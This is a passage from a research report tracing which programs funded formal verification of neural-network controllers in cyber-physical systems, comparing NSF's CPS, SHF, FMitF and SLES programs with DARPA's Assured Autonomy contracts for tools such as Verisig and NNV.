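Researchers now write "AI-enabled" slightly more often in the abstracts considered here. Shoukry wrote "AI-controlled" in 2019 and "Learning Enabled" on the 2024 poster. Ruchkin used "learning-enabled" in the title of one 2025 award and "AI-enabled" in the abstract of another. Six of the 133 posters that CPS-VO lists for a meeting of the program's investigators have "learning-enabled" in their titles.

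The newer abstracts vary more in what they promise. Several researchers propose to measure and manage the risk that a guarantee fails, rather than only prove safety in advance. The University of Florida's *Ruchkin Receives NSF CAREER Award* (2025) describes a $600,000 project on the assumptions behind guarantees for closed-loop systems. In the CPS-VO abstract, Ruchkin plans to identify these assumptions, check them before and during operation, and help the system recover when one fails. In the car example, the software might detect that the brakes are weaker than the model assumes. The project addresses the weakness that Shoukry's poster acknowledged.

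Ruchkin's other 2025 project concerns anomalies, such as unusual sensor data. Its abstract on CPS-VO proposes formal guarantees for a "calibrated prediction of safety confidence". If a calibrated monitor reports 95 percent confidence in many situations, the system should stay safe in about 95 percent of them. This is useful to an operator but allows failures in the rest. Another recent project on CPS-VO (2525849) uses monitoring because it can work with approximate knowledge of a system, while traditional formal methods need exact models.

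The shift is one of emphasis, and the sample is small, with six projects and a few others for comparison. Nuzzo proposed using probabilities and checks during operation as early as 2019. In an abstract from the early 2020s on CPS-VO, Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn of Iowa State University wrote that guaranteeing all requirements under all conditions is generally infeasible, and proposed to study which requirements a system should prioritize. Sankaranarayanan's 2026 project still aims to cover every behavior in advance.

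The social benefits promised in the abstracts have also changed. Sznaier and Camps (2020) and Bak (2023) planned outreach to underrepresented groups. Ruchkin instead mentions workforce training in the CAREER abstract, and Sankaranarayanan adds "national health, economic prosperity, and public safety".

### Why "CPS" in a title is not enough

NSF funded some projects on neural network controllers for cyber-physical systems through programs other than Cyber-Physical Systems. K-State Today's *Pavithra Prabhakar funded by NSF for research on artificial intelligence-based cyber-physical systems* (2020) reports a $450,000 award to Kansas State University for the formal verification of such systems. Prabhakar planned to shrink large networks into "interval neural networks", which are easier to analyze. The project fits the subject as well as any in the table, but its full title on CPS-VO begins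 with "SHF: Small", which refers to NSF's Software and Hardware Foundations program. ProQuest lists the award under NSF's Division of Computing and Communication Foundations.

A listing on CPS-VO therefore doesn't prove that the CPS program funded the work. Neither does a poster at the program's meetings, since the list of 133 posters includes one on aligning language models. The label at the start of an award's title is a better guide. The title of Sznaier's award begins with "CPS:Medium" and Sankaranarayanan's with "CPS: Small", and the copy of NSF's record for Sankaranarayanan's award also names the CPS program.

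CAREER titles have no such label. Prabhakar's earlier CAREER award was for verifying cyber-physical systems, and ProQuest lists it under the same division as the SHF award. Shoukry, Nuzzo and Bak all prepared posters for the CPS program's 2024 meeting, so the program probably funded their projects. The evidence that it funded Ruchkin's CAREER award is weaker, consisting of the title and the CPS-VO listing.

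The table leaves out award 2441334, a CAREER project by Dung Tran, the first author of the NNV paper, because neither the award's title nor the public copies of its record name the CPS program. Tran began the project at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln and continues it at the University of Florida, whose *Dung Tran* page gives dates of April 2026 to January 2030. According to the abstract, which OpenGrants reproduces from NSF's record, Tran plans to use star sets with probabilities attached to verify systems in which several learned components interact. The result would be an estimate of how likely a system is to meet its requirements.

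## Who paid for the tools: the CPS program, DARPA or others?

The evidence that DARPA funded Verisig and NNV, two tools for verifying cyber-physical systems, is stronger than the evidence that the CPS program did. Both teams held contracts under DARPA's Assured Autonomy program. The papers on both tools also credit NSF grants, but the two credited for NNV came from programs other than CPS, and it is less clear which program awarded Verisig's one NSF grant.

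### DARPA's Assured Autonomy program

DARPA (2017) announced the program on August 16, 2017. Its manager, Sandeep Neema, argued that existing safety standards were written mainly for systems with a human operator and assume that a system stops learning once it is in service. DARPA considered it impractical to run autonomous vehicles until their accident rate could be compared with that of human drivers, since this could take millions of physical trials over decades. Simulation reduces the number of trials but gives little confidence about rare disasters.

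DARPA wanted "continual assurance" instead, meaning evidence of safety that engineers gather at design time and keep checking and updating while the system operates. Its program page, *Assured Autonomy*, defines a learning-enabled component as one driven by knowledge it acquires and updates through learning while it operates. A strict reading would exclude a network with fixed weights. But DARPA kept the definition general on purpose, and its examples include image classifiers and controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Ivanov and colleagues list "Learning-Enabled Components" among the keywords of the Verisig paper, although their method assumes that training is over.

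Proposals were due in October 2017, according to HigherGov's *Assured Autonomy* (2017), a record on a website that collects US procurement data. Vanderbilt University, where NNV was developed, started work in April 2018. The University of Pennsylvania (Penn), where Verisig was developed, also received a contract, as did companies such as HRL Laboratories and Rockwell Collins. SAIL (2018), a research group at Imperial College London, also announced funding from the program.

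DARPA's program page gives no budget, but some of the contracts are public. AFCEA's *Air Force Research Laboratory Examining Autonomous Cyber Systems* reports $7.8 million for Rockwell Collins and $7.2 million for Vanderbilt, about $15 million together, from a competition with 34 offers.

Vanderbilt's contract later grew to $9.9 million, and its end date moved from April 2022 to August 2024, as HigherGov's *FA875018C0089* records. That is about sixteen times the average CPS award. (Roughly a tenth of the money came from emergency laws passed during the COVID-19 pandemic.)

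The first phase lasted 18 months and ended with demonstrations on vehicles, which DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes:

- **In the air:** the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT worked with Boeing on a small aircraft taxiing at an airfield. Their software detected an obstacle and steered around it. When something obscured the camera, it stopped the aircraft.
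- **On land:** HRL ran its tools on a military off-road vehicle. A learned component sorted laser-scanner readings into ground and not ground, so that the vehicle could avoid obstacles.
- **Under water:** Vanderbilt and Penn worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that inspected equipment on the seafloor without a map of the area.

Neema said important work remained before anyone could use these technologies in the real world, and planned to spend the second phase on larger systems, more hazards and changing environments. By May 2022, William Martin had taken over as the program's lead, according to *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a page from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing.

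### How a DARPA contract differs from an NSF grant

At DARPA, a program manager chooses the problem and looks for teams to solve it. The Congressional Research Service report *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* describes a flat organization whose managers serve limited terms and have the freedom to take risks on new ideas.

The teams then work toward set products. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* lists algorithms that verify neural networks, monitors that estimate how far to trust a network's output, and a set of engineering tools that combines them. The team also had to build a small robot that moves like an underwater vehicle. According to the page, the verification algorithms should handle networks such as VGG-16, a large image classifier, in an acceptable time, for example under 60 minutes at design time.

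This target concerns perception, not control. It may help explain why NNV handled much larger networks for images than for control.

DARPA also had the final choice of test vehicles. In HRL Laboratories' *The ExACT Tools for Safe Autonomy* (2018), a team member said they did not yet know which ones DARPA would choose.

With an NSF grant, investigators propose their own question and other researchers review the proposal. The investigators can change their approach more freely than DARPA's teams if the first idea fails. But NSF also required demonstrations from its Medium and Frontier CPS projects, and DARPA's teams published their methods much as they would have under a grant. DARPA wanted assurance for vehicles with learned components, but it didn't tell Penn to rewrite a neural network as a set of differential equations.

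### The funding, paper by paper

Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge funding for Verisig from contract FA8750-18-C-0090 with DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, NSF grant CNS-1837244, and a grant from the Office of Naval Research. The contract is part of DARPA's Assured Autonomy program. Penn Engineering's *Integrated Static and Dynamic Approaches to High-Assurance for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes the project under that contract and lists Verisig first among the project's eight lines of research.

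The Air Force laboratory probably administered the contract without funding it. The procurement record for Vanderbilt's contract, which is numbered just before Penn's, lists an Air Force office as the awarding office and a DARPA office as the funding office.

It is less clear which program made the NSF grant, because the letters CNS in its number refer to a division, Computer and Network Systems, rather than a program. The CPS program makes awards through this division, but so do others. The National Science Foundation's *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF)* shows that the division also takes part in that program. The first two digits of the grant number date the proposal to fiscal year 2018, when both programs had open calls. The grant may well have come from the CPS program, but the number isn't enough to confirm it.

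NNV's funding is better documented. The 2020 paper credits DARPA contract FA8750-18-C-0089, two grants from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, and two NSF grants that it labels by program: 1910017 from Software and Hardware Foundations (SHF) and 1918450 from Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF). It labels none of the five awards as CPS funding. The CPS program has supported other work by the same group, though. Taylor Johnson, who leads the group, lists CPS, SHF and FMitF as separate sources of NSF funding in a 2025 CV.

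The 2019 paper on reinforcement learning control by Tran and colleagues introduced the star method that NNV uses for control loops. Its record in NSF's public repository lists award 1739328 but no program. The paper also has a looser tie to DARPA through the *NNV Design Studio* page on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the website for the DARPA program's software. That page lists the paper as a reference and credits DARPA with supporting NNV "in part".

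*Sherlock*, a 2019 demonstration abstract, describes a tool that uses Flow* to help over-approximate the behavior of a plant under a neural network controller. The tool also uses any bad runs it finds to improve the controller's training. The abstract's repository record lists NSF awards 1740079 and 1750009 but, again, does not name the program behind them.

| Work | DARPA contract | NSF award and program | Other funders |
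|---|---|---|---|
| Verisig (2019) | FA8750-18-C-0090 | 1837244, program not named | Office of Naval Research |
| NNV (2020) | FA8750-18-C-0089 | 1910017 (SHF); 1918450 (FMitF) | Air Force Office of Scientific Research |
| Reinforcement learning control (2019) | No number given; linked to the program by DARPA's tools website | 1739328, program not named | None listed |
| Sherlock (2019) | None listed | 1740079 and 1750009, program not named | None listed |

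The "none listed" entries are weak evidence that no other funder was involved, because the last two rows rely on NSF's repository, which tracks work that NSF funded. A paper can have a DARPA contract that doesn't appear there.

### How much an acknowledgement proves

Documents about the same tool can credit different funders. The main Verisig paper names DARPA, NSF and the Navy, while the Verisig page on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal mentions only DARPA. *Demo* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2019), a two-page paper on Verisig for a workshop held the day before the main paper's conference opened, credits no funder. A reader who started with it could conclude that Verisig had no outside funding.

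Acknowledgements don't give amounts either, and a contract's value is a poor measure of what one tool cost. Vanderbilt's $9.9 million paid for monitors, engineering tools and a robot as well as NNV, and Penn's contract covered seven lines of research besides Verisig.

The acknowledgments also don't show which funder paid for which part of the work. One grant might pay a student who writes the software and another a professor's summer salary, but the paper lists both in the same paragraph. A single grant can also appear on many papers. The FMitF grant credited for NNV is also in the repository record of the *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report*, which covers the 2021 round of the friendly competition.

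The funders of older work that a tool depends on may go uncredited. Verisig uses Flow* for its hardest computation, and Xin Chen, Erika Ábrahám and Sriram Sankaranarayanan published Flow* in 2013, five years before the DARPA contracts. Whoever funded Flow* helped to pay for Verisig, but the Verisig paper's acknowledgement covers only the new work.

It is unclear whether the researchers would have built these tools without DARPA. Johnson writes that the Vanderbilt group began to work on neural network verification around 2017, "driven in part" by its participation in Assured Autonomy. The contract didn't start until April 2018, and the numbers of the two NSF grants date those proposals to fiscal year 2019, by which time the group had already written several papers on the subject. Some of the interest therefore seems to have come before the money, but DARPA published its call in August 2017,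 and the group may have started with that call in mind.

DARPA's influence on the direction of the work is easier to see. Johnson reports that the group and Northrop Grumman verified safety requirements for underwater vehicles with neural network controllers. DARPA's program had paired Northrop Grumman with Vanderbilt and Penn, and a university group seems unlikely to have chosen underwater vehicles otherwise.

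### NSF's other programs

NSF has long funded formal methods through several programs. *Formal Methods at the National Science Foundation* (Amla, 2019) lists SHF as one of the computing directorate's core programs, FMitF as a program that spans the directorate, and CPS as one that also involves other directorates and agencies. A proposal to verify a neural network controller could plausibly go to any of the three. SHF suits work on the verification method, while FMitF brings formal methods researchers together with specialists in another field.

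FMitF research projects could receive up to $750,000 over four years in the competition that closed in January 2019. In the latest call, the National Science Foundation (NSF) raised the limit to $1 million and the program's yearly budget from $10 million to $10.5 million. That yearly budget is only slightly more than DARPA's contract with Vanderbilt. NSF has since archived the call, whose last deadline was in February 2026.

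In 2023 NSF also set up Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), a program whose name includes DARPA's term "learning-enabled". It awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects that year, in partnership with the private funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF accepted a second round of proposals in early 2024 and does not appear to have issued a new call since. SLES is separate from the CPS program, and its projects did not have to involve a physical machine. An SLES award, like an SHF award, is therefore not evidence of CPS funding, even when the project involves a car or a drone.

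### Links between the agencies

The two agencies' communities overlap. Johnson co-led a 2022 NSF workshop on safety and trust in AI-enabled systems, where researchers gave NSF their views on what became SLES. Kathleen Fisher, an invited speaker, directed DARPA's Information Innovation Office, which had issued the call for Assured Autonomy.

The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal (2021) runs DARPA's tools on CPS-VO, a website that DARPA shares with the CPS program, so finding NNV there doesn't mean that the CPS program paid for it.

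Some people have also been involved in both the DARPA and CPS programs. Oleg Sokolsky of Penn co-wrote the Verisig demonstration paper and was on the faculty team for Penn's DARPA project. In 2025 he was one of the three presenters of NSF's slides on the CPS program.
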